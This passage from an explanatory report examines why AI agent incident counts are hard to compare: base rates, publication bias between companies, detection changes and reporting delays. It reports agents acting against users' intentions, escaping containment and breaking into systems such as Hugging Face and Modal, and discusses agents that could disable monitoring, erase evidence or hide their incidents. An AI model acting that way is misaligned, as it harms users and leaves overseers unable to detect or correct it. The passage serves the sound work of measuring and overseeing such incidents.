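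Frequency is harder to measure because it depends on what counts as an incident and what it is compared with. Anthropic's first three cases involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The four cases together involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts in the wider search. Most of those transcripts had nothing to do with attacking computers, so the first rate is a better guide to how often incidents occur when a model has instructions to attack and a route to the internet. Databases also group events differently. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) puts break-ins at Hugging Face and at the cloud company Modal into one entry, while someone counting agents would get 700 for Hugging Face alone.

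Comparing companies can be just as misleading. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. Of the 24 that came from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. Anthropic had published long reports that describe such cases, so the counts don't show that Claude misbehaves seven times as often as OpenAI's models. None of the 44 agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, but an agent that did would be the least likely to appear on the list. METR warns that much worse incidents may have gone unreported or uncaught.

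Changes in detection can also make the recorded trend the opposite of the true one. Suppose agents cause ten incidents a month and companies catch one in ten. If better monitoring raises that to one in two, the recorded number rises from one a month to five, though the true number hasn't changed. Suppose the true number then doubles to 20, but agents get better at hiding and companies catch only one in five. The recorded number falls to four.

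Delays in discovering and reporting incidents distort the counts for recent months most. Most of OpenAI's 19 published cases happened in May or June, so a graph by month would show a peak and then a rapid fall. Some of that fall may be real, since OpenAI tightened its controls over the summer. But OpenAI published four June cases in October, and it had not learned of three of them until August or September. It could still be discovering incidents from the autumn well into 2027. The AI Incident Database dates the Medicare breach to June, so its June count rose when the news came out in September.

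METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder. If the logs also recorded how many runs each company had checked, the frequencies would be much easier to compare. But companies decide whom to let in, and METR acknowledged that, while drafting its report on OpenAI, it was aware that the report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. Lawsuits could also discourage voluntary disclosure, which is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory. Even compulsory logs would omit incidents that nobody had detected.
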